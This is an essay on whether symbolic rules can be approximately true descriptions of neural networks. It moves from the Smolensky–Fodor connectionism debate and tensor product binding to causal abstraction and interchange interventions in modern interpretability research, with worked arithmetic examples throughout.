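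Ramsey, Stich and Garon were arguing against the everyday view of beliefs. On this view, as Stich (1994) summarises it in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, beliefs and desires are "functionally discrete" states that have meanings and help to cause behaviour. For example, if Alice has two reasons to go to her office, to send some e-mail and to talk to her assistant, we assume that she might have gone for only one of them. In the network, all the weights contribute to all the answers, so it makes no sense to ask which stored sentence produced a given answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs.

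They considered the objection that a belief might be a pattern of activation rather than a set of weights. They answered that people keep their beliefs when they aren't thinking about them, whereas patterns of activation come and go. This is a reasonable answer for beliefs, but many rule-level descriptions don't require anything so permanent. When adding numbers, for example, a carry has to last only until the next column. The argument is therefore weaker against variables in a calculation than against stored knowledge.

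Andy Clark gave a different reply, which Stich discusses in the same review. Clark argued that the everyday view of beliefs involves no claim about separate inner causes, so nothing inside a network could refute it. Stich answered that philosophers, himself included, had been guessing what ordinary people think, and that someone would have to do the research. He was also no longer convinced that whether beliefs exist depends on what ordinary people think about them.

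### Real patterns

Clark had borrowed his reply from Daniel Dennett, who offers a way to keep higher-level entities without finding a separate part for each. Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a more compact description of the data than a list of every detail. His example is a picture of ten rows of 90 dots, which form five black squares with white squares between them. Random noise changes some of the dots. We could transmit the picture dot by dot, using 900 bits, or we could describe the squares and then list the dots that differ. The table gives the approximate minimum number of bits for the list.

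| Share of dots changed | Bits needed to list the changes |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 73 |
| 10 per cent | 422 |
| 25 per cent | 730 |
| 50 per cent | 900 |

At 1 per cent noise, the squares are obviously there. At 25 per cent, mentioning them still shortens the description. At 50 per cent, the picture is pure noise and mentioning them saves nothing. A pattern can therefore be real even if the data don't fit it perfectly, as Smolensky's view requires. Dennett also accepts that two people may describe the same data with different patterns, one simpler and the other with fewer exceptions, and that there may be no fact about which is right. The same situation arose when Rumelhart and colleagues' network settled into a state representing a bedroom with a sofa.

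Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off. A certain group of five squares, called a glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. None of the rules is about gliders, but anyone who sees one in empty space can predict where it will be after 4,000 steps without working out what happens to each square. The prediction is exact until the glider meets something else, and then it may fail completely.

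The carry rule passes Dennett's test easily. Writing out the adding network's answers for all one million pairs of numbers up to 999 takes about 11 million bits. The network answers 0 for each of the 900 pairs it gets wrong, so someone who knows the carry rule needs only a list of those pairs to reproduce all the answers, and that list takes about 18,000 bits.

Sutton's objection to Clark also applies to a purely practical reading of Dennett. Explanations in terms of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, were interesting and useful, but phlogiston doesn't exist. Dennett could reply that the chemists found real patterns in burning and were wrong only about the substance. By the same reasoning, rules could be real patterns in what a network does, but this leaves open whether anything inside the network corresponds to them. The printed table of the adding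 network's answers would also pass Dennett's test.

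## The objection that matching outputs is not enough

The carry rule predicts the entries in the printed table as well as it predicts the adding network's answers, although no carrying takes place in the table. The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine, commenting on Smolensky's 1988 article, thought symbolic rules could be approximately true of his networks only in this empty sense. The rules would give roughly the right answers but a false account of how the network reaches them.

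Stich had argued that networks contain nothing we could identify with symbols. Antony and Levine went further and claimed that Smolensky's position fails whatever networks turn out to contain.

### A dilemma about approximate truth

Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A symbolic theory explains behaviour by claiming that a system really has structured representations and operations that respond to their structure.
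2. Such a theory can be approximately correct in two acceptable ways. It can be an idealisation, which is right except for glitches in the physical material. Or it can describe one subsystem among several, so that it can't predict what the whole system will do.
3. A theory that only predicts the right outputs for given inputs isn't approximately correct in either way.
4. Either symbolic structure helps to explain a network's processing or it doesn't.
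5. If it doesn't, the appearance of structure is an accident, and the symbolic theory's account of why inputs lead to outputs is "fantasy".
6. If it does, perhaps because the initial weights and the learning rule make the network respect that structure, then the network simply implements the symbolic processes.
7. So the symbolic theory is either implemented or false, and it can't be approximately true in Smolensky's sense.

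A pocket calculator with a worn key does arithmetic except when the key sticks, so arithmetic is an idealised description of what it does. A phone with a calculator app also does arithmetic, but you can't predict everything the phone does from arithmetic alone. Antony and Levine thought Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance was like the phone example.

Neither sense fits the adding network with weights of 3. It has no other subsystem that could have caused its answer to 995 + 5, and it would give the same answer on perfect hardware. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, makes a similar point about Smolensky's networks. A description in terms of symbols would fully predict how a classical program runs on physically flawless neurons, but it would still be imprecise if the same neurons ran one of Smolensky's networks.

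Smolensky replied that Antony and Levine had committed the Extremist Fallacy by allowing only two options. He thought they had implicitly rejected his Principle of Approximate Explanation without arguing against it.

Step 3 seems right, because if matching outputs were enough, the printed table would qualify. The weak point is step 6. In the adding network with weights of 3, the carry helps to cause the answer, and we can use the update equation to work out which sums the carry rule covers. Yet the network doesn't implement the rule in Smolensky's strict sense, because it gets some sums wrong. Antony and Levine could use "implement" more loosely to include this case, but then their view would differ from Smolensky's only in wording.

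Their better reply is that a carry is a single number, whereas the theories they defended are about structured representations, such as sentences with a subject and an object. To answer them fully, Smolensky needed to show that a pattern of activation can have parts that work as symbols.

### Coffee with and without a cup

Fodor and Pylyshyn explain what they mean by such parts, or constituents, with two small machines. One machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears, it writes "P". The expression "A&B" literally contains an "A". The other machine is a network in which a unit labelled "A&B" excites a unit labelled "A". Only the label has parts, and the network would run the same if we replaced the labels with nonsense words. Replacing each unit with a pattern of activity across a hundred smaller units wouldn't by itself give the network constituents,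 since a piece of that pattern need not mean anything.

Fodor and Pylyshyn think thoughts must have real constituents because thought is systematic. People who can think that Jack loves Jill can also think that Jill loves Jack. A system that builds both thoughts from the same three symbols has this ability automatically. But if a network represents a thought just by switching on its units for "Jack", "loves" and "Jill", it will be in the same state for both thoughts.

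Smolensky's article uses a suggestion Pylyshyn made in a 1984 debate. To find a network's pattern for coffee, we subtract its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. Smolensky imagined units for features such as "upright container with a handle", "hot liquid", "burnt odour" and "brown liquid touching porcelain". The container cancels out and the other three remain. If we start with a can of ground coffee instead, only the burnt odour is likely to remain, and a coffee tree would give yet another result.

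These features are finer-grained than everyday concepts, but that alone doesn't make the account non-symbolic. Antony and Levine pointed out that symbolic theories in linguistics already divided words into phonemes and analysed verbs such as "kill" into simpler concepts that few speakers would recognise. The symbol for coffee in Smolensky's networks is unusual because its form changes with the context, whereas the written word "coffee" stays the same whatever words surround it.

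Smolensky argued that the resemblance between the coffee patterns serves almost the same purpose as using the identical word "coffee" in different sentences. Whether it does depends on the units that receive the patterns. If a later unit responds mainly to the burnt odour, coffee in a cup and coffee in a can will affect it almost equally, so they are the same symbol for that unit. A unit that responds mainly to porcelain will respond to them quite differently. We could measure this in a real network, but Smolensky had only an imagined list of features. The list also doesn't explain how a network could distinguish "Jack loves Jill" from "Jill loves Jack".

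### Tying names to roles

To keep track of who loves whom, a network has to tie each name to a role. Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), gave a general method. One vector represents the filler, such as Jack, and another represents the role, such as subject. Their tensor product is a grid that contains every entry of the first vector multiplied by every entry of the second. To represent a whole sentence, we add the grids for its filler-role pairs:

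s = Jack ⊗ subject + Jill ⊗ object

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, and the example omits the verb for brevity. Let Jack be (1, 0, 1) and Jill be (0, 1, 1). Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0.6, 0.8), so they overlap by 0.6. The grid has three rows and two columns, so a network would store it in six units.

| Row | Jack as subject | Jill as object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
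| First | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Second | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Third | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.6, 0.8 |

To find the subject, we take the inner product of each row of the sum with the subject role, (1, 0). The result is (1, 0.6, 1.6), which is Jack plus 0.6 of Jill. Its inner product is 2.6 with Jack and 2.2 with Jill, so a later stage that picks the best match will recover Jack exactly. In a 2012 paper, Smolensky described a process that could do this kind of cleanup, with an attractor at the vector for each permitted symbol structure.

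We can avoid the error by using a different vector, (1, −0.75), to retrieve the filler. Its inner product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role, so applying it to the three rows gives (1, 0, 1), which is exactly Jack. This works whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* links the two conditions to two ways of learning. Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, recovers the fillers if the roles don't overlap. Widrow-Hoff learning, which adjusts connections to reduce errors, needs only linear independence.

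Overlap matters less in large networks. Two random vectors of length 1 with n entries typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 entries. If a sentence contains one other filler-role pair, the simple read-out adds about 1 per cent of that pair's filler. With 100 other pairs, the errors partly cancel, and their sum is about a tenth as long as the filler we want. With 10,000 other pairs, the sum is about as long as the filler we want. However, the method needs a lot of units, since a grid for fillers with 1,000 entries and roles with 10,000 has ten million.

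This gives Smolensky a network in which a symbolic description is approximately true of structured representations, and we can calculate the error. It also matches one of the limits he listed in 1988, since the error disappears as the overlap approaches zero. But the designer chose the vectors, so the example shows only that such networks are possible.

### Whether an absent part can cause anything

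In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1990/1991) considered whether this kind of representation escapes Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if the first is present whenever the second is. The written sentence "Jack loves Jill" always contains the word "Jack", but Jack's vector, (1, 0, 1), doesn't appear in either column of the grid. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that a part that isn't present can't cause anything, and concluded that the network's processes can't respond to Jack as a part of the sentence.

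A small calculation shows that this does not follow. To swap subject and object, the network can replace the two numbers in each row, a and b, with 0.6a + 0.8b and 0.8a − 0.6b. The rows of the sum then become (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (1.6, 0.8), which is the grid for "Jill loves Jack". The same weights work for every pair of names, including names the network has never represented. So the rule "swap subject and object" is exactly true of what the network does, although the network never extracts Jack or Jill.

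Antony and Levine's dilemma leaves out this possibility. A symbolic program for the same task might remove both names and put each in the other's place. The network doesn't work that way, so it doesn't implement the program. But the match between their outputs isn't an accident. They match because the network's weights depend only on the roles and are the same for every row.

This fits Smolensky's later view that a symbolic rule can describe exactly what a network computes, but not exactly how. His 2012 paper concludes that if the mind works this way, the symbol-manipulating algorithms that traditional AI looked for don't exist. He therefore agrees with Antony and Levine that the symbolic account of the steps can be false, but he can still explain why the rules describe the results correctly.

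Guarini and Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), disagree about what to call such a system. Guarini says it isn't an implementation of a classical system, because classical systems work by manipulating constituents that are present. Aydede says that any system with a combinatorial syntax and processes that respond to it has a language of thought, however it stores the parts. On that view, a successful tensor product network would be a new kind of symbol system. Fodor and McLaughlin seem to take it as obvious that processes can respond to structure only if the parts are physically there, and Aydede notes that they never argue for this claim.

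Much of this disagreement is about the word "classical". Both sides could accept the calculation above and agree on which rule holds and which steps the network takes.

One of Fodor and McLaughlin's two other objections was that we can break a vector into a sum in endless ways, so nothing makes Jack and Jill the real parts of the grid. Guarini answers that the same is true of written sentences. We could divide "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", but a classical machine doesn't, because its designers built it to divide sentences at the spaces. What counts as a part depends on how the system processes the representation.

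Fodor and McLaughlin's other objection was that nothing about networks in general requires them to be systematic. A designer could wire one that can represent "Jack loves Jill" only if it can also represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini replies that tensor product networks are a specific architecture, and that any network of this kind that can represent "Jack loves Jill" can automatically represent "Jill loves Jack". Robert Hadley, a computer scientist, doubted that any existing connectionist system would satisfy Fodor and McLaughlin if their analysis were correct. They were asking why all minds are systematic, but to judge whether a rule describes one particular network, we need to know only whether that network is systematic.

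### What learned networks did with structure

The philosopher David Chalmers (1993) argues in *Connectionism and compositionality* that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument against networks proves too much. On his reading, they begin with a network that has one unit per concept, show that it can't combine concepts properly, and say that spreading concepts over many units makes no difference. If that were right, no network could represent structured thoughts. But everyone in the debate agrees that a network can implement an ordinary computer, which can represent them. Chalmers compares the argument to a proof that life is impossible on every planet, from a scientist who then adds that Earth is an exception.

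Chalmers traces the mistake to an assumption that each concept has a fixed place in the network. In a tensor product network, the pattern for Jack depends on Jack's role. Networks can learn to do something similar. In one of his experiments, a network learned to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" into vectors, and a second network learned to turn the vectors for active sentences directly into vectors for their passive versions. The second network got about 65 per cent of new sentences right. When the compressing network had already been trained on every sentence, the second network got all the sentences new to it right, which suggests that most of the errors came from the compression.

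Other learned networks matched a rule only on familiar examples. *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture* (Holyoak and Hummel, 2000) describes a network that Mark St. John trained on a million short stories. In one kind of story, a person decides to go somewhere and then drives there. On familiar stories, the network's outputs matched the rule "people drive to the place they have decided to go to". But when St. John gave it a story in which George decides to go to the airport, the network typically had George drive to the restaurant or the beach, the destinations in the training stories.

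Holyoak and Hummel concluded that a network can't generalise properly without a way to tie roles to fillers. Current language models finish a story like George's without difficulty, so we can't take this failure as a limit on networks trained from examples. The failure does show that a rule can fit a network's outputs on a very large sample without describing much of how the network produces them, because the rule covers any destination and St. John's network had learned only about particular ones.

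### "Something of a miracle"

The philosopher Jay Rosenberg raised a different objection in a 1990 article about Smolensky's position. He agreed with Smolensky about what it would take for symbolic theories to relate to networks as Newtonian mechanics relates to quantum mechanics, but thought it would be "something of a miracle" if they did. A programmer writes a symbolic program so that its formal steps follow the meanings of its symbols, whereas a network's behaviour comes from statistical patterns over many units that individually mean nothing. Rosenberg saw no reason why the laws of these two systems should agree even approximately, unless someone had deliberately built the network to implement the program. He preferred a division of labour between networks and symbol processors, an approach Smolensky had dismissed as "blandly ecumenical".

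Smolensky's clearest examples fit Rosenberg's exception rather well, because their designers built symbolic structure into both the circuit network and the tensor product networks. Training a network on correct examples would also explain why its answers match the rules, but not why its inner workings would match them.

Some tasks, though, also restrict a network's inner workings. By Casey's theorem, a network that reliably adds numbers of any length under noise, one column at a time, must be in different internal states after columns that leave a carry than after columns that don't, even if its designer did not build in carrying. The network then agrees with the rule internally because it does the task well.

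This answer to Rosenberg helps only with tasks that a small machine can do. His doubt is still reasonable for something as complicated as understanding a sentence, especially if the only evidence for a symbolic theory is that it predicts the outputs.

### The past tense

The best-known test of these ideas was Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network. It had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, so the same 211,600 connections produced both "walked" and "went".

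Young children often say "went" at first, then "goed" for a period, and later "went" again. Rumelhart and McClelland's network made similar errors. They first trained it on ten common verbs, eight irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. Smolensky explained that in such a network, the connections that are strong enough to produce "went" at first are too weak once many regular verbs have strengthened the connections that favour "-ed". The network recovers only after it develops further connections that cancel the "-ed" when the verb is "go".

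A defender of rules can accept all of this. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the same quantum processes underlie both rule-following and rule-breaking behaviour, and nobody takes this as evidence against rules. A network would threaten the symbolic view only if it showed that the two kinds of behaviour are also no different at the level of symbols. They think that even if "went" is an exception only because most verbs follow the pattern of "walked", a classical theory can easily include that fact.

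In a long 1988 critique of the network, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued that children's errors don't depend on a sudden increase in regular verbs like the one in the network's training. They also pointed out that the network receives only sounds, so it can't give "ring" and "wring", which sound the same, their different past tenses, "rang" and "wrung".

Their most relevant evidence was that the network failed on about a third of the 72 regular verbs that Rumelhart and McClelland had kept out of its training. It produced no clear output for "jump" or "pump", and its past tense of "mail" was "membled". The rule "add -ed" keeps the stem, whatever it is, and attaches an ending. Someone who follows it may wrongly say "goed", but has no reason to turn "mail" into "memble". The network had no operation for keeping a stem. It had learned which sounds in a stem tend to go with which sounds in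 the past tense, so it could reproduce a stem only if the stem's sounds were familiar enough.

"Add -ed" is therefore approximately true of this network's answers, though it fails for about one in three new regular verbs. It isn't even approximately true of how the network produces those answers, because the network doesn't preserve the stem as a unit. This is the kind of case Antony and Levine had in mind. The rule would not satisfy Smolensky's principle either, unless someone could derive from the network's equations a range of verbs for which the rule holds.

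Andy Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, distinguishes two ways a symbolic theory of competence might relate to a network. On the "Newtonian" account, which he attributes to Smolensky, the theory describes an idealised subset of the network's behaviour, but the network has no knowledge of the theory, even tacitly. On a "rogue" account, one of two systems, or one of two aspects of a single system, embodies the theory.

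For the past tense, a Newtonian account would use a single network for all verbs and treat "add -ed" as a summary of what the network does with most of them. Pinker's own theory, which has the form Clark calls rogue, combines a rule that works on any stem with an associative memory for irregular verbs. When the memory supplies a form such as "went", it blocks the rule. Antony and Levine could call the rule approximately correct on this theory, because the rule exactly describes one of two subsystems.

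The two accounts make different predictions about unfamiliar verbs. If people have a rule that applies to any stem, they should add "-ed" just as easily to a verb that sounds like no other. In 1993, Sandeep Prasada and Pinker found that people were fairly comfortable with regular past tenses of odd-sounding invented verbs, while Rumelhart and McClelland's network did badly with them and turned "frilg" into "freezled". But in 2003, Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes found that similarity affects regular verbs too. People rated a regular past tense higher when the invented verb resembled a group of real verbs that are always regular, such as those ending in an "f" sound. This counts against a theory with one all-purpose rule, though Albright and Hayes explained it with many narrower rules, not a network.

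The worst errors were also specific to the 1986 design. In 2018, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a more modern network that gave the correct past tense for nearly all new regular verbs. A year later, Maria Corkery and colleagues found that copies of such a network with different random starting weights varied considerably in how well they matched people's judgements of invented verbs.

The modern network's accuracy makes "add -ed" a much better description of its outputs. But accuracy doesn't show whether the network keeps the stem as a separate part or handles "walked" and "went" in the same way. To find out, someone would have to change the stem's representation inside the network and check whether the new stem still receives the right ending.

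## How to measure whether a rule description is approximately true

If rules can be approximately true of a network, one false rule can be closer to the truth than another. Scientists often compare theories this way. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes Karl Popper's example that we might doubt Einstein's theory of gravity and still think it a better approximation to the truth than Newton's. Philosophers call closeness to the truth "truthlikeness" and have found it surprisingly hard to define.

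### Why truthlikeness is hard to define

The sun has eight planets. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), "there are nine planets" is false but much closer to the truth than "there are nine billion planets". It is arguably also closer than the true statement "the number of planets isn't nine".

Popper proposed a definition of closeness to the truth in the early 1960s. He divided everything that follows from a theory into true and false consequences. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences, A has no false consequences that B lacks, and the two theories don't have exactly the same consequences.

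In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. We can see why by comparing two false rules for the adding network with weights of 3. The school rule is wrong about 0.09 per cent of the pairs of numbers up to 999. A rule that ignores carries altogether is wrong about 83 per cent of them. But the school rule doesn't count as closer to the truth:

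- The school rule correctly implies that the network answers 100 for 95 + 5, and wrongly implies that it answers 1000 for 995 + 5. So it implies the false statement that the network gives both answers. The no-carry rule doesn't imply this, so the school rule has a false consequence that the no-carry rule lacks.
- The no-carry rule implies that the network answers 90 for 95 + 5. So it also implies "if the network answers 1000 for 995 + 5, then it answers 90 for 95 + 5". In standard logic this statement is true, because its "if" part is false. The school rule doesn't imply it, so the no-carry rule has a true consequence that the school rule lacks.

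We can build a statement like one of these for any two different false theories. If we compared only the theories' true consequences, as Popper was tempted to do, we could improve any false theory by adding an absurd claim to it. For example, "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets".

Other philosophers looked at how closely the world a theory describes resembles the actual one. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) says this approach uses descriptions of possible worlds that are as complete as our language allows. We could then count each description's mistakes, but Miller pointed out that the count depends on which variables we use. His example was about the weather, but carries in addition also illustrate the problem. The sum 567 + 433 produces a carry in every column. Suppose description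 A gets only the units carry wrong and description B gets all three wrong.

| | Carries from units, tens and hundreds | Mistakes | Units carry, and whether each other carry matches it | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1, 1, 1 | | 1, same, same | |
| Description A | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, different, different | 3 |
| Description B | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0, same, same | 1 |

We can calculate either set of variables from the other, so both contain the same information. Logic alone gives us no reason to prefer the set without "same as the units carry", even though that variable may seem artificial. With a network, we can at least ask which variables an experimenter can change separately.

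### Comparing interventions at two levels

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that calculate some of them from others. To intervene on a variable, we set it to a value of our choice, ignore its own equation and leave the other equations alone. Causal abstraction is a relation between two such models, a low-level one (here, the network) and a high-level one (the rule). It needs a map τ that translates states of the network into states of the rule, and a map ω that does the same for interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express the requirement like this:

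τ( Run(network after i) ) = Run( rule after ω(i) )

Here i is any intervention we allow on the network, and "Run" means calculating all the variables. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. Or we can translate the intervention, apply it to the rule and run the rule. Both must give the same result. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the rule must also predict the network's ordinary answers.

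This test is much stricter than matching outputs. For example, a machine that adds two numbers from 0 to 99 could be described in two ways. In the carry description, the machine adds column by column and carries, as taught in school. In the table description, it looks up the pair of numbers in a 10,000-row table and copies out the answer. The two descriptions agree on every answer.

An interchange intervention can tell them apart. The experimenter runs the machine on one sum, the source, and records the state of one part. The experimenter then runs the machine on another sum, the base, while replacing that part's state with the recorded one. For example, the base could be 42 + 35 = 77, which has no carry, and the source could be 18 + 27 = 45, which has one.

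| Machine | What the experimenter copies from the source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carry description | The carry | 87 |
| Adding network with weights of 12 | c after the units column | 87 |
| Machine with a table | The whole row number | 45 |
| Machine with a table | The last digits of both numbers | 85 |

The carry description predicts 87, which is 77 plus an extra ten. The adding network gives this answer because the swap changes c from almost 0 to almost 1. The lookup-table machine has no carry to copy. It gives the source's answer if the experimenter copies the row number, and it looks up 48 + 37 and gives 85 if the experimenter copies only the last digits.

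Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base-source pairs for which the machine gives the answer that the high-level model predicts. Over all pairs of two-digit sums, the adding network scores 100 per cent on the carry description, and copying the last digits in the table machine scores 10 per cent. But copying a part that has no effect on the answer scores 50.5 per cent, because the base and the source have the same carry about half the time. A score near 50 per cent may therefore be no evidence that the copied part represents the carry.

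Interchange interventions use only values that the network reaches on actual inputs, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the rule holds for other values. The network with weights of 3 also scores 100 per cent on two-digit sums, since c after the units column is always either at most 0.12 or at least 0.73. But suppose we set c to 0.6 by hand during 90 + 5. Our translation counts this as a carry, so the rule predicts 105. The network loses the carry in the next column and answers 5. We can ignore this failure if we care only about ordinary sums, but not if we plan to alter the network.

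### How large the error is

The requirement above allows no error. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) argues that high-level models in science generally meet it only approximately, and shows how to measure the error. We choose a distance between high-level states and use it to compare the results of the two routes. If the distance is never more than α, for any allowed intervention in any circumstances, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error α, and it is exact when α is 0.

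Beckers and colleagues also define several averages, which can give very different results. For the adding network with weights of 3 and numbers up to 999, suppose the allowed interventions set c after the units column to a value it takes in some other sum, and the distance is the difference between the final answers. The network departs from the carry rule only when c after the units column is 0.73, a value produced by digits that add to ten, and the digits in each of the other two columns add to nine. Its answer is then 1,000 too low.

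| How we measure the error | Error |
|---|---|
| Largest over all sums and interventions | 1,000 |
| Average over sums, with c set to 0.73 | 10 |
| Average over sums, and over the values of c that stand for a carry | 2 |
| Average over sums, with no intervention | 0.9 |

In 1 per cent of sums, the digits in each of the other two columns add to nine, which gives the average of 10. The next figure is smaller because only a fifth of the digit pairs that produce a carry add to exactly ten, and the rest produce a stronger carry that survives. Beckers and colleagues justify this kind of average with the example of setting a room to 70°F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could produce the right average temperature, but nobody means that when they adjust the heating, so it makes sense to give that case little weight.

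The size of the error also depends on how we measure the distance between answers. If we write the answers with leading zeros and count wrong digits, the largest error is 1 instead of 1,000. Beckers and colleagues leave this choice to the researcher because it depends on what the model is for. We have to decide which errors matter before we can say how good a rule is, but after that, the size of the error is a fact about the network.

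This makes Smolensky's Principle of Approximate Explanation more precise. It replaces his circumstances C with a set of inputs and interventions, and his degree of approximation with the largest error within that set. The largest error in the example falls to zero if we leave out every case in which a carry must cross two consecutive columns of nines.

Small errors can also grow between levels. If a network only approximates the brain, a rule that fits the network perfectly may fit the brain badly. Beckers and colleagues prove that the map from the low level to the high level can multiply an error by a factor that depends on the map. In the adding network, changing c from 0.499 to 0.501 after the hundreds column changes the answer by 1,000.

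### Variables spread over several units

In the adding network, c alone holds the carry. But suppose in another network, the sum of two units' activations represents the carry and their difference represents something else. The base state is (3, 1) and the source state is (5, 7). Copying either unit's activation from the source changes both the sum and the difference. To change only the carry, we have to combine the source's sum of 12 with the base's difference of 2, which gives (7, 5). Geometrically, we rotate the axes, replace one coordinate and rotate back.

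Geiger and a different group of colleagues developed a method called distributed alignment search to find such rotations. The researcher proposes a high-level model and decides how many rotated coordinates each of its variables gets. A program then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until interchange interventions give the answers that the high-level model predicts. The researcher measures how often the predictions are correct on interventions that the program didn't use. Geiger and colleagues report that in one trained network, no set of units matched the variables of the proposed algorithm, but rotated coordinates did.

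### When the map does the work

The definition of causal abstraction allows maps other than rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, if we allow any reversible map of each layer, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that does the task. The test then can't distinguish a true account of the network from a false one.

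This can happen with the machine that looks up sums in a table. The row number identifies both numbers being added, so we can calculate from it whether their last digits produce a carry. We can then define "set the carry to 1" during 42 + 35 as "go to the row for 50 + 37". The machine answers 87, as the carry description predicts, but only because we added the carry ourselves when we chose the row.

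This trick fails for 99 + 90. With an extra carry, the carry description predicts 199, and no row has that answer. Sutter and colleagues assume that this never happens, because every layer has states that lead to each possible output. They also assume that:

- no layer loses information about the input
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables
- the possible inputs can form a list, even if it is infinitely long.

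They argue that these assumptions are reasonable for most networks, though they accept that there are exceptions.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps using reversible neural networks. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that both contain matching items or neither does. The candidate algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. With rotations as the maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer of a network that had learned the task, which seemed to show where the network kept the results of its checks. With the more complex maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80 per cent even in untrained networks with random weights.

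They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The complex maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. An untrained model can't do this task, so these results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gets the answers right. They are also a stronger version of the warning from Kolen's untrained network, whose clusters matched the states of a grammar it had never learned.

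Two further experiments suggest how to guard against this. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but contained names already used to train the maps. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new names, they found no good map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the complex map was still perfect and the rotation did reasonably well. This is evidence that the untrained model's perfect score depended on details of the names. It also shows that holding back some examples isn't enough if they closely resemble the ones used to train the map.

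The other experiment used networks whose algorithm was already known. "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" always gives the same answer as "Q and (P or R)", but the two formulas have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the first formula's steps and others to use the second's. With rotations, the right formula scored about 100 per cent, while the wrong one scored about 75 per cent in one case and 65 per cent in the other. With complex maps, the difference almost disappeared.

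This is good evidence that simple maps can tell two algorithms apart when complex ones can't. But the training had forced the networks to keep the intermediate results in particular units, where even a map that doesn't transform the units could find them. A network trained normally might store a variable in a way that no rotation can isolate. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found something like this in small recurrent networks, which stored a symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's length. Sutter and colleagues call the problem a dilemma because simple maps may miss real variables and complex maps may find variables that the network doesn't use.

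### Several explanations for one network

Simple maps don't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR out of simpler logic gates. For example, we can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or we can check whether either input is true without the other. They asked which arrangement a network had learned. The network they describe in most detail has two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every possibility.

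They first searched for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85. They could interpret each part as an arrangement of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, all consistent with its activations. They then started with two arrangements of gates and searched for units that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each arrangement.

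When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations in the first kind of search rose from 38 to 910,000. In the second kind, fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations but didn't eliminate the ambiguity.

These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network might compute the same thing twice. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small noise they added, so a wrong interpretation has few chances to fail. By comparison, two-digit addition has 10,000 inputs and 100 million base-source pairs. The problem may not go away with harder tasks, though. In the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes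 handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 parts that each reproduced the output of those layers.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that explanations aren't unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Several explanations may likewise be equally useful for predicting and controlling a network, but we need stricter criteria if we want to know what it is really doing. In their experiments, even the simplest explanation wasn't unique. They suggest also requiring evidence that the parts of the network an explanation leaves out make no difference.

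An explanation doesn't seem to need to be unique to be approximately true, just as Dennett's real patterns didn't have to be unique. It matters more whether competing explanations predict different results for some untried intervention or input, because then we can test them. If their predictions are always the same, it is less clear what we would gain by choosing between them.

### Predicting new cases

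Geiger, Harding and Icard accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem and still use causal abstraction to define implementation. They would say that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, even if the map between the two is extremely complicated, because we could in principle use the map to control the network. They deny that every such claim explains much.

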